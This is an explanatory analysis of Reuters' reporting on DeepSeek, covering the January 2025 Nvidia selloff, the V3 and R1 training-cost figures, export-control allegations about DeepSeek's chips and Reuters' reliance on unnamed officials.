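# Reuters' coverage of DeepSeek and China's frontier AI race

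## The January 2025 market fall and the cost figures behind it

Reuters is an international news agency that sells its stories to newspapers, broadcasters and websites, which reprint them in full or shortened, often under their own headlines. Some clients republish the stories automatically. The Indian site ThePrint ran Carew, Cooper and Banerjee's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, a Reuters story of 27 January 2025, with a notice that the report was "auto generated from the Reuters news service" and that ThePrint took no responsibility for its content. Outlets that reprint a Reuters story therefore reprint its errors too, and may miss later corrections.

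DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI in its trading. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded High-Flyer, is DeepSeek's controlling shareholder. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that High-Flyer bought 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips in 2021 and spun DeepSeek off in May 2023. High-Flyer funded the new company itself because outside investors saw no business model in it. In early 2025 the two still often shared staff and computers.

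DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and run them. V3 is a base model, the general-purpose product of the first and largest stage of training. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives V3 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training V3 further to work through intermediate steps before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The researchers had V3 attempt mathematics, coding and logic problems many times, checked the final answers against fixed rules, and adjusted the model to favour whatever had produced correct ones. The resulting model, R1-Zero, reasoned well but mixed languages and was hard to read,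 so they trained R1 itself in several further stages, partly on curated examples.

### The story of 27 January 2025

Technology shares fell on Monday 27 January, a week after R1's release. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies want, lost just under 17%, or $593 billion in market value. This was the largest one-day loss for any company on Wall Street and more than double the previous record, also Nvidia's. Carew and colleagues reported that its share price dropped $24.20 to close at $118.42. The Nasdaq fell 3.1% and the Philadelphia semiconductor index, which tracks chip companies, fell 9.2%.

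Reuters attributed the fall to the appearance of a cheap Chinese model and investors' fear that companies like Nvidia could lose their lead. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at a wealth-management firm, told Reuters that the world might need fewer chips, power stations and data centers if DeepSeek really had built a better product, and Reuters kept that condition in its report.

Most of the other sources also came from finance. They were a portfolio manager whose firm owned almost a million Nvidia shares, which Reuters disclosed, an unnamed trading executive, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose posts called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". The story also included a remark by President Trump about a wake-up call. Its information about the technology came largely from DeepSeek, through a research paper and a post on the company's WeChat account. It quoted no independent researcher who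 builds or studies language models. This sourcing is normal for a market report written within hours, and it probably explains why the market figures are much better than the technical ones.

The timing makes it hard to attribute the one-day fall to a single cause. R1 came out on a Monday. Two days later, according to the Reuters story, AI-related shares "rallied sharply" on the announcement of Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. In December, DeepSeek had already published the cost figure that alarmed investors, so any bad news for Nvidia in cheap Chinese training had been public for a month before the fall.

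Later studies treat the delay differently. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists R1 as two events, the release on 20 January and its "market recognition" on the 27th. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. That paper also warns that the window overlapped with an earnings season and that its returns are unadjusted, so they do not estimate R1's effect. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) places the peak of public attention a week after release, by which time DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US store. The app's rise, which Carew and colleagues mentioned in their second paragraph, may be the best single explanation for why the fall came on that Monday.

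The pattern of losses is better evidence than the timing. A general scare, perhaps over the Federal Reserve rate decision due two days later, would have pulled down most shares. Yet the Dow Jones index of large companies rose that day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market*. The losses were concentrated among companies that supply the AI build-out. Vertiv, which makes data-center equipment, fell 29.9% and the power company Vistra 28.3%, while Microsoft, which buys chips in bulk, fell 2.1%. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that American firms with high exposure to generative AI, which stood to benefit from cheaper models, gained 1.2% around the release relative to firms with low exposure. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if investors were repricing the inputs to AI.

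So DeepSeek was very likely the trigger, but the size of the fall was partly due to how expensive the shares already were. Before the fall, Nvidia traded at nearly 60 times its earnings, compared with 22 for the S&P 500, according to the next day's story, Reuters' *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025). The story also noted how much money investors had put into a small number of such stocks. But it made a stronger causal claim than the earlier coverage, stating that the selloff "was the result of a free AI assistant" rather than of investors' worry about a model.

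Nvidia's shares began a small recovery almost at once. They rose 2.5% in after-hours trading on Monday and were up more than 5% before Tuesday's opening, but the gain had slipped to 2% when Reuters reported on the session. A share that has lost 17% must rise about 20% to regain its earlier price, so a 2% gain recovered about a tenth of the loss. Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the view on Wall Street that the reaction was "overdone". *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* reports that Nvidia fell 4.6% around the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. That fall is also hard to attribute to the release alone, because chip stocks were in wider trouble.

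### What the story got wrong about the technology

Carew and colleagues dated the launch of V3 to 10 January, but that was when DeepSeek released its app. V3 had come out in December. The January date should have looked doubtful, because the same sentence relies on a paper published "last month" to describe the model. The reporters made the reverse mistake near the top of the story, where they wrote that DeepSeek had launched its assistant "last week". The new release that week was R1. These errors are small, but they make the news look more recent than it was, and so hide the delay that makes the market's reaction hard to explain.

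A worse error came from Daniel Morgan, the portfolio manager with the Nvidia shares. Reuters paraphrased him as saying that DeepSeek's model is for mobile phones and PCs "rather than data centers", and added no comment. This is false of both V3 and R1. At one byte per parameter, their 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes, dozens of times the memory of a phone. People use the models on their phones, as they do ChatGPT, but the models run in data centers. The remark has some truth because DeepSeek had also released six small models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, made by distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The smallest of these do fit on a personal device, but they were not what had topped the app store.

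The error matters because Morgan's advice to buy depended on it. Morgan reasoned that DeepSeek does not compete for the data center, so the makers of data-center chips are safe. The conclusion may still have been sound for a different reason. Patel and colleagues argued that same week that cheaper models were already raising demand for Nvidia's chips, and pointed to rising prices for the H100 and its successor.

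Reuters attributed to DeepSeek, in the second sentence of the story and again on Tuesday, the claim that its technology "uses less data". DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest open-weight model from an American company. But DeepSeek used less computation. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, compared the 30.84 million chip-hours used for Llama with the 2.788 million used for V3, a factor of eleven.

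DeepSeek's claim that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use than o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, is one technical statement that holds up quite well, and Reuters attributed it properly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, compared the list prices for a million tokens of output and found that R1 charged $2.20 against o1's $60, a factor of 27. But it attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's larger profit margins, so the ratio of prices is a poor guide to the ratio of costs.

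### How the two cost figures are built

Carew and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800 chips, the version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, "spending less than $6 million". That figure is the number of chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek published the hours for V3 in December 2024. It published no comparable figure for R1 until September 2025, when the journal *Nature* printed a revised version of the R1 paper with a long supplement.

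| Stage | H800 chip-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3, total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1, total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |
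| **V3 and R1 together** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The chip-hour totals follow from the descriptions of the runs. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 chip-hours per trillion, for a total of 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. R1-Zero ran on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,376 chip-hours, and R1 ran on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours, or 40,960 chip-hours.

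A company could invent cost figures that multiply correctly, so Epoch AI checked V3's figure by estimating how much computation the training needed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so V3 needed 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A 55-day run on 2,048 H800s would deliver that total if the chips worked at about 23% of their theoretical peak, which is an unremarkable rate. Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting and thought that, if anything, the puzzle was why the run had cost so much. It also guessed that R1's additional training had cost about $1 million, and said this was as likely to be too high as too low. DeepSeek later disclosed a figure less than a third of that.

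The arithmetic is correct, but calling the result "spending" is misleading. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, according to Patel and colleagues, so the $2 rate is a notional rent and nobody paid a bill for $5.576 million. The V3 report also states that its total covers only the official training run, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component to see what it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. R1's $294,000 has the same gaps, and its cost table also omits the team's first trials of its methods, which used A100 chips and a smaller model.

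Reuters left all this out on 27 January. That same day, Fortune (2025) reported that several experts called DeepSeek's claims "likely misleading or downright untrue". Only the charge of being misleading has held up for the $5.6 million figure, and it applies more to how people repeated the figure than to how DeepSeek published it. Reuters mentioned scepticism about the costs on 28 January but didn't say what the sceptics objected to.

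The most cited outside estimate of DeepSeek's total spending comes from Patel and colleagues, who published it four days after the fall. They estimated that the company had spent about $1.6 billion on servers and a further $944 million to operate them, and said they were confident that hardware spending over the company's history was "well higher than $500M". They compared the $6 million figure to taking one part from a product's bill of materials and calling it the cost of the whole product. Deccan Herald, citing a report from Patel's firm, gave the server total as $1.3 billion instead.

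These sums are some three hundred times the cost of V3's run. The figures can both be true, although many readers took the larger ones as a refutation, because the estimate covers a stock of around 50,000 chips that High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared for trading, research, training and inference (running finished models for users), while V3's run used 2,048 of them for two months. The estimate is much less certain than the figure for V3, because it rests on SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market and on a count of DeepSeek's chips that Nvidia and American officials dispute. Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's computing needs because the total would reveal more chips than it admitted to. DeepSeek later reported using 512 chips for under two weeks, which is evidence against the suspicion if one trusts the disclosure, though that total leaves out failed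 experiments.

### The September 2025 cost story

Reuters returned to the subject when the *Nature* paper came out. Eduardo Baptista's report, *DeepSeek's Hit AI Model Cost Much Less to Train than Reported* (2025), opens by saying that DeepSeek "said it spent $294,000 on training its R1 model", much less than the figures reported for American rivals. Five paragraphs later, it compares this with a 2023 statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that "foundational model training" cost "much more" than $100 million.

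Foundational model training means making a base model. DeepSeek's equivalent is V3, which cost $5.576 million, a figure the story omits. The story instead compares the last and cheapest stage of DeepSeek's work with the first and most expensive stage of OpenAI's, which makes DeepSeek look at least 340 times cheaper. Including V3's cost reduces the ratio to about 17. Even that ratio should be treated with caution, because Altman did not say what the $100 million included and the two models come from different years. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold every year, which would account for a good part of the remaining gap.

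Two other details in the Reuters story add to the confusion. Reuters described training costs as the expense of running many powerful chips "for weeks or months" to process huge quantities of text and code. This fits V3's training but is a poor description of R1's, which took 278 hours, less than twelve days, and consisted mostly of the model attempting problems. Reuters also wrote that R1 was trained for "a total of 80 hours" on 512 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $82,000, so the numbers in the story do not fit together. The $294,000 total also includes 198 hours for R1-Zero and 5,000 chip-hours for data.

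The longer version, Reuters' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just $294,000 to train* (2025), rewords Altman's remark and moves it down a paragraph. It mentions V3 in a passage on whether DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's outputs, but gives no cost for it. The shorter text at CTV News omits V3. None of these reprints carries a correction.

The missing context was in print before Reuters' story reached those sites. Elizabeth Gibney wrote in *Nature*'s own news report of 17 September, which Scientific American republished as *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that the $294,000 "comes on top of the $6 million or so" that the company had spent on the base model. She added that the sum was still well below the tens of millions that rival models were thought to have cost, so the correction makes DeepSeek's achievement smaller and more believable without erasing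 it. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* also noted that the figure excluded V3, for which it had seen estimates from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Even the AI newsletter *Nvidia and OpenAI make a deal*, which repeated the comparison with Altman's figure, added that R1 had started from V3.

Reuters' article is still defensible, because a reader who finished it would have known to be wary of the $294,000 figure. It attributed the figure to DeepSeek in its opening words and again when it described the *Nature* article. It also reported that American companies and officials had questioned DeepSeek's statements about its costs and technology, and that OpenAI had never published detailed figures for any of its releases. Reuters read the supplement closely enough to find DeepSeek's first admission that it owned A100 chips, which was arguably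 the better story.

DeepSeek's number was probably right for what it measured, and the misleading comparison was Reuters' own. The doubts Reuters passed on, however, were about DeepSeek's honesty, and attribution is the usual protection against a source that may be lying. The attribution was also sometimes lost before the story reached readers. The Sun Malaysia's *DeepSeek spent only US$294,000 on R1 training* presented the company's claim as fact. The headline over Baptista's version, that the model had cost "much less to train than reported", suggested that the new figure replaced the old $5.6 million, when it was an addition to it.

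## The reports on DeepSeek's chips

The cost figures for V3 and R1 are based on hours of H800 chip use, so their accuracy depends on DeepSeek's account of its hardware. American officials and competitors have questioned that account since January 2025. Reuters has published several of their allegations, two as exclusives, its label for stories with information it says no other outlet has published.

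In October 2022 the United States barred Nvidia from selling the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then sold the H800 there until the US barred that too in 2023. The ban also covers Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Owning a barred chip does not by itself prove a breach of US export controls, because DeepSeek or High-Flyer may have bought it while the sale was legal.

### Wang's 50,000 chips and High-Flyer's 10,000

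Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data for AI developers, told CNBC in January 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s. A month later, Reuters' *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* reported that Wang had produced no evidence and had not answered the agency's requests for it. DeepSeek had not responded to the claim either. SemiAnalysis also estimated around 50,000 chips, but its count included several types, so it does not support Wang's claim.

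Reuters had much better information about an older set of chips. High-Flyer spent 1.2 billion yuan on two computing clusters in 2020 and 2021, and the second, Fire-Flyer II, held its roughly 10,000 A100s. China's securities regulators were puzzled that a hedge fund needed so many chips but decided not to intervene, according to a person with direct knowledge of officials' thinking. The cluster was already running when the US barred the A100. Three people told Reuters that DeepSeek's low-cost success rested on this long investment. If they are right, much of the company's advantage came from chips that were bought legally.

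Reuters seems to have forgotten part of this by September 2025, when it reported in a story on R1's training cost, as printed by CTV News, that DeepSeek "acknowledged for the first time it does own A100 chips". DeepSeek had described them thirteen months earlier. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek staff, including Liang, reports in its abstract that they had deployed 10,000 A100s. The cluster had about 1,250 machines, each with eight A100s of a cheaper type. By DeepSeek's own measurements, each chip had about 83% of the speed of those in Nvidia's standard system, and the whole cluster cost about half as much.

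In the sentence Reuters quoted from the *Nature* supplement, the researchers wrote only that they had "utilized the A100 GPUs" to prepare experiments with a smaller model. They didn't mention owning the chips. The news was that A100s had been used in R1's development, which is a smaller discovery than the one Reuters announced. The mistake is also unfair to DeepSeek, because "acknowledged" suggests a company admitting to wrongdoing, and High-Flyer had bought these chips lawfully.

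### The exclusive of June 2025

Reuters' *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, published on 23 June 2025, relies mainly on an interview with one senior State Department official, who spoke anonymously and made two groups of allegations.

One group of claims concerned DeepSeek's ties to the Chinese state. The official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. The official also said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its suppliers, and had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. Reuters wrote that it could not verify the procurement data, and it offered no document or second source for the other claims. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy.

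The procurement records are weaker evidence than they seem. V3 and R1 are open-weight models, so an army laboratory can download them without dealing with DeepSeek, and a tender that names one of them may reflect only such a download. The official said that the support went "above and beyond open-source access". Technology services would go beyond it, but Reuters gave no example of one.

The official also said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls, and was trying to access data centers there remotely. When Reuters asked whether the company had evaded the controls, the official declined to say. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it obtained after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number.

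The official said DeepSeek had "access" to "large volumes" of chips, which could include chips it rented abroad without breaking any rule. Near the end of the story, Reuters explained that Chinese companies could still lawfully use barred chips in data centers outside the restricted countries, unless the company was on a trade blacklist or the exporter knew that it was helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The three other sources made the more serious claim that DeepSeek had obtained chips for itself.

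Nvidia replied that its own review found DeepSeek had "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". That could be true of the chips used to train V3 and R1 even if DeepSeek also held some H100s. Nvidia would also struggle to trace chips that had passed through intermediaries, and it had good reason to hope there were none.

NDTV's headline says DeepSeek "evaded" the controls, a stronger claim than the official was willing to make. The Indian broadcaster notes that its staff did not edit anything except the headline, so the word may not be Reuters' own. NDTV's AI-generated summary goes further, changing "sought to use" shell companies to "uses".

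Reuters' own later wording also departed from its original reporting. In September it wrote that "U.S. officials" had told it about large volumes of H100s procured after the controls took effect. That comb ​ines the one official's description of the quantity with the three other sources' account of the timing, and it refers to several officials when there was only one. By then Reuters was presenting the allegation as background, which few readers would think to check.

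Some evidence has since emerged that the official was not alone. According to a June 2026 Reuters report, summarised in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), an interagency committee approved DeepSeek in 2025 for the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Two people told Reuters that the administration had held off on listing the company to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. The committee's approval suggests that officials in several departments regarded DeepSeek as a security risk, but it does not show how good their evidence was. The decision to hold off is weak evidence either way, because the reported reason was diplomatic.

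### The Moolenaar letter

The next major story was about H800s, chips that Nvidia had sold to China legally. Reuters' *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China’s military* (28 January 2026) describes a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China. Moolenaar had obtained Nvidia records from 2024 and wrote that the company's engineers had helped DeepSeek "achieve major training efficiency gains". Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) adds that Nvidia had proposed offering DeepSeek as a product for businesses.

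Both outlets quoted the phrase "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", which Moolenaar had taken from Nvidia's records. Reuters also quoted an internal boast that V3 needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. Neither noticed that both passages appear almost word for word in DeepSeek's own technical report on V3, where DeepSeek calls it "our" co-design. Nvidia's staff were probably repeating a public paper. Nvidia may well have given substantial help, but these two quotations are poor evidence of it.

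Reuters included the parts of the letter that favoured Nvidia. Moolenaar conceded that there had been no public sign of military use at the time, and that Nvidia had treated DeepSeek as "a legitimate commercial partner deserving of standard technical support".

The claim of later military use is harder to assess. Reuters supported it only by noting that it had reported "last year that U.S. officials believe DeepSeek is aiding China's military". That report, the June exclusive, cited only one official. Nvidia responded that the Chinese military has plenty of domestic chips and would be foolish to depend on American technology, but did not address whether the military uses DeepSeek's models.

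### The "confirmation" of February 2026

In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter. They said that smugglers had sent the chips to data centers in countries that were allowed to buy them, then dismantled the servers and brought the parts into China. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) adds that the equipment had first passed inspection in those data centers.

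Reuters followed on 23 February 2026 with *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. A senior Trump administration official, again unnamed, said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which were "likely" clustered at its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official also said the US believed DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of the chips. The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and neither DeepSeek nor the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, responded.

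The opening sentence is carefully worded. It attributes the claim to the official, who "said" it, and adds that it "could represent a violation". Five paragraphs later, Reuters calls the same claim "U.S. government confirmation of DeepSeek obtaining the chips". It uses the word "confirmation" again in the closing lines, where it credits The Information with the earlier report and presents the government's confirmation as its own news.

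"Confirmation" is too strong; "assessment" would have been accurate. One anonymous official does not speak for the government, and the department responsible said nothing. Confirming a report also requires independent knowledge that it is true, and Reuters could not establish whether the official had any. The official might have seen intelligence, or might have relied on the same people who had talked to The Information. The earlier report is stronger evidence about the chips because its six sources described a smuggling route, which the official would not discuss.

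The outside comments made the claim sound more settled. Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, both former National Security Council staff under President Biden, spoke of "brazenly violating" the controls and of "smuggled Blackwells". Reuters quoted nobody who doubted the claim, but it did include the policy argument against tighter controls, that selling chips to China gives companies such as Huawei less reason to catch up with Nvidia.

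Reuters also reported that the official thought the model had probably relied on distilling models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar allegations. Reuters explained distillation as having an older, more powerful model "evaluate the quality of the answers" from a newer one. Ordinarily, though, one model (the student) just learns to imitate the answers of another (the teacher), which needn't be older or grade anything.

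A variant called on-policy distillation comes closer to Reuters' description. The student writes the answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the model released two months after the exclusive, DeepSeek used this method to merge its own specialist models into one. DeepSeek had full access to those models, whereas a customer of a rival's service normally receives little more than finished text. The allegation against DeepSeek is essentially that it copied American models' answers, which a reader could not have learned from Reuters' definition alone. DeepSeek has said that it did not intentionally use synthetic data generated by OpenAI.

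### Relying on unnamed officials

There is a good case for publishing stories like these. The US government learns about smuggling largely from secret sources, and an official who disclosed that information openly could lose a job or face prosecution. DeepSeek provides little information to weigh against the government's, and Reuters reported in February 2025 that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. A senior official's belief is also newsworthy, even if mistaken, because it can lead to sanctions.

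The objections to anonymous sources are just as serious. *Anonymity and believability*, a Toronto Metropolitan University teaching text for journalists, quotes the ethicist David Boeyink, who argues that an anonymous source "speaks without accountability" and that readers lose the chance to judge the source for themselves. The sources here also probably had an interest in the outcome. In February 2026 Washington was arguing over the H200, a chip more powerful than the H800. President Trump had agreed to let Chinese companies buy the H200, but shipments had stalled over the conditions. A report that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwells could help either side, as evidence that China can't be trusted with American chips or that the bans don't work. Reuters described the dispute but didn't indicate where the official stood in it.

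Reuters' published rules, *Standards & Values*, allow a story from a single anonymous source only "in exceptional cases". The source must be trusted and have "direct knowledge of the situation", and the story must go through a special authorisation procedure. Reporters should weigh the source's motive and say explicitly what they don't know. They must never "cite sources in the plural when we have only one".

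The June story meets these standards fairly well. Reuters named the official's department, looked for other sources, and said twice that it had failed to verify something. The February story is weaker because it gives neither the official's department nor any sign that the official had direct knowledge. The September reference to "U.S. officials" appears to break the rule on plurals, unless some of the three other sources in June were also officials. Even then, only one person had spoken of "large volumes". Both exclusives are good evidence of what people in the US government believed, but much weaker evidence of what DeepSeek owned.

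### What trained V4

DeepSeek has not made clear which chips it used to train V4. The infrastructure and pre-training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* omit the type of chip, the number and the hours, all of which DeepSeek gave in its V3 report. They do mention that DeepSeek tested one technique, which overlaps calculation with communication between chips, on both Nvidia's processors and Huawei's Ascend line. The reported speed gains are for inference and for generating answers during reinforcement learning, so the passage reveals little about which chips did the main training.

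V4's existence is no sign of smuggling. V4-Pro, the larger version, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, its training needed about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3's. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, its 2,048 H800s would have finished in a little over five months. This rough estimate leaves out the smaller version, V4-Flash, the extra computation for very long inputs, and all the experiments beforehand. Still, DeepSeek could plausibly have trained V4 on chips that it held lawfully.

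Huawei has been more forthcoming. Reuters' *DeepSeek's new AI model V4 adapted to run on Huawei chips* (2026) reports that Huawei said its chips were used in V4's training. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which draws on Reuters, narrows this to part of V4-Flash's training. Quartz (2026) pointed out that it is unknown how DeepSeek divided the work between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

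In April, Reuters presented V4 as "underlining China's growing self-sufficiency". Only two months earlier, it had reported a US government "confirmation" about DeepSeek's forthcoming model, but the version of the April story printed by the Emirati site Emirates 24/7 does not mention Blackwell or Inner Mongolia. It says that DeepSeek had acknowledged using Nvidia chips but had not commented on whether they were subject to export bans. If the February story was right, V4 was at least as much evidence of dependence on American chips as of self-sufficiency, and readers in April needed to know that.

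Later reports suggest that Huawei's share of the training was small. In September 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cited two people who said Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) described full training on Huawei's chips as still to come. According to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026), a Huawei-led team further trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend chips, but it started from DeepSeek's finished model.

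In November 2026, the United States targeted the routes by which chips reach China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on the Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). It also restricted sales to third-party data centers abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Blackwell equipment has certainly been reaching China. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes one of Nvidia's most powerful systems at a data center called the Yangtze River Delta Project. That makes the February allegation more believable, but the site is not the one in Inner Mongolia that the official described.

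Evidence from the models themselves would be more useful than a claim from another anonymous official, because other researchers could check it. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. These may be the kind of trace the official expected DeepSeek to remove.

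## The reports on DeepSeek's next models and its Chinese rivals

Reuters' reports on DeepSeek's plans also rely heavily on unnamed sources, but they are easier to check than its reports on chips. Anyone can see whether a model came out, and a deal with another company usually leaves some public evidence within months. By that test, Reuters has been much more reliable on DeepSeek's business dealings than on its release dates.

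### The R2 exclusive

On 25 February 2025, a month after the market fall, Reuters published an exclusive about R1's successor, which it called R2. Three people familiar with DeepSeek said the company was bringing the launch forward. Two of them said it had planned to release R2 in early May but now wanted it out as early as possible, though they gave no new date. DeepSeek hoped the model would write better code and reason in languages other than English.

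DeepSeek's own list of releases up to 13 November 2026 has no R2. During 2025 the company released new versions of V3 in March and R1 on 28 May, then V3.1 in August, an experimental V3.2 in September and the finished V3.2 on 1 December. DeepSeek (2025) presented V3.2 as a "reasoning-first" model for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. V3.2 could work with or without a stage of explicit reasoning, so it could do the jobs of both V3 and R1, which is probably why DeepSeek dropped the R series.

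The sources may still have described a real plan. DeepSeek updated R1 in May, about three weeks after the date they gave. One guess is that it meant this update to be R2 but decided it was too small a step. Readers of the exclusive would have expected a new generation of model within about ten weeks, but DeepSeek took fourteen months to release one, V4.

Much of the rest of the article has held up better. Reuters interviewed a dozen former employees and people at quantitative funds (which trade using mathematical models) who knew High-Flyer. They described a company that worked more like a research laboratory than a business. Most of the staff were interns and recent graduates, and two former employees said they usually worked eight-hour days, in an industry known for twelve-hour days, six days a week. Benjamin Liu, a researcher who had left the previous September, said Liang "gave us control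 and treated us as experts".

High-Flyer paid for all this. One of its executives said in 2020 that the fund was reinvesting 70% of its revenue, mostly in AI research. According to a rival fund manager, a senior data scientist at High-Flyer could earn 1.5 million yuan a year, while competitors rarely paid more than 800,000. Liang also avoided spending heavily on apps so that DeepSeek could concentrate on its models.

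Reuters was less precise about the technology. It credited DeepSeek's low costs partly to multi-head latent attention, which it said lets a model "process different aspects of one piece of information simultaneously". That roughly describes ordinary multi-head attention, which language models had used since 2017. DeepSeek's version saves memory by compressing the numbers a model stores for every earlier token as it writes, so each chip can serve more users or handle longer texts.

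Adnan Masood of UST, an American technology-services company, told Reuters that R1 often used three times as many tokens for reasoning as OpenAI's smaller model, o3-mini. Comparing prices per token therefore exaggerates how much cheaper R1 is per answer.

### V4's dates and Huawei's head start

On 23 February 2026, in its story about Blackwell chips, Reuters described DeepSeek's latest model as "set to be released as soon as next week". Two days later, in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), Reuters reported that the model had been expected around the Lunar New Year, 17 February, and that DeepSeek was among several Chinese companies expected to present new models "this month". The V4 preview came out on 24 April, seven weeks after the week mentioned in the 23 February story.

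The wording does not make clear whether the first of these dates came from the US official or was Reuters' own background, and Reuters did not say who expected the other two. "As soon as" gives only the earliest possible date, so Reuters was never strictly wrong, but most readers would take it as a forecast.

Reuters was more accurate in April, when *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that V4 would probably launch within a few weeks. V4 launched exactly three weeks after that report.

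Reuters reported on 25 February, citing two people, that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks with V4, while the American AI chipmakers Nvidia and AMD had received no early access. Developers normally share a major model with the leading chipmakers before its release so that the chipmakers' engineers can adapt the low-level programs that carry out the model's calculations. Until they do, the model may run much more slowly than the chip allows.

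Events have supported the claim about Huawei. CP24's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips*, a reprint of Reuters' launch story, reports that Huawei had worked closely with DeepSeek so that V4 could run across Huawei's full line of Ascend systems. That would have been hard without early access to the model. The two companies have continued to work together. On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its models for users on Ascend chips, according to *#DeepSeek 新聞*, a running summary of DeepSeek news on the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. DeepSeek reported a speed of 138 tokens per second for a single stream of output.

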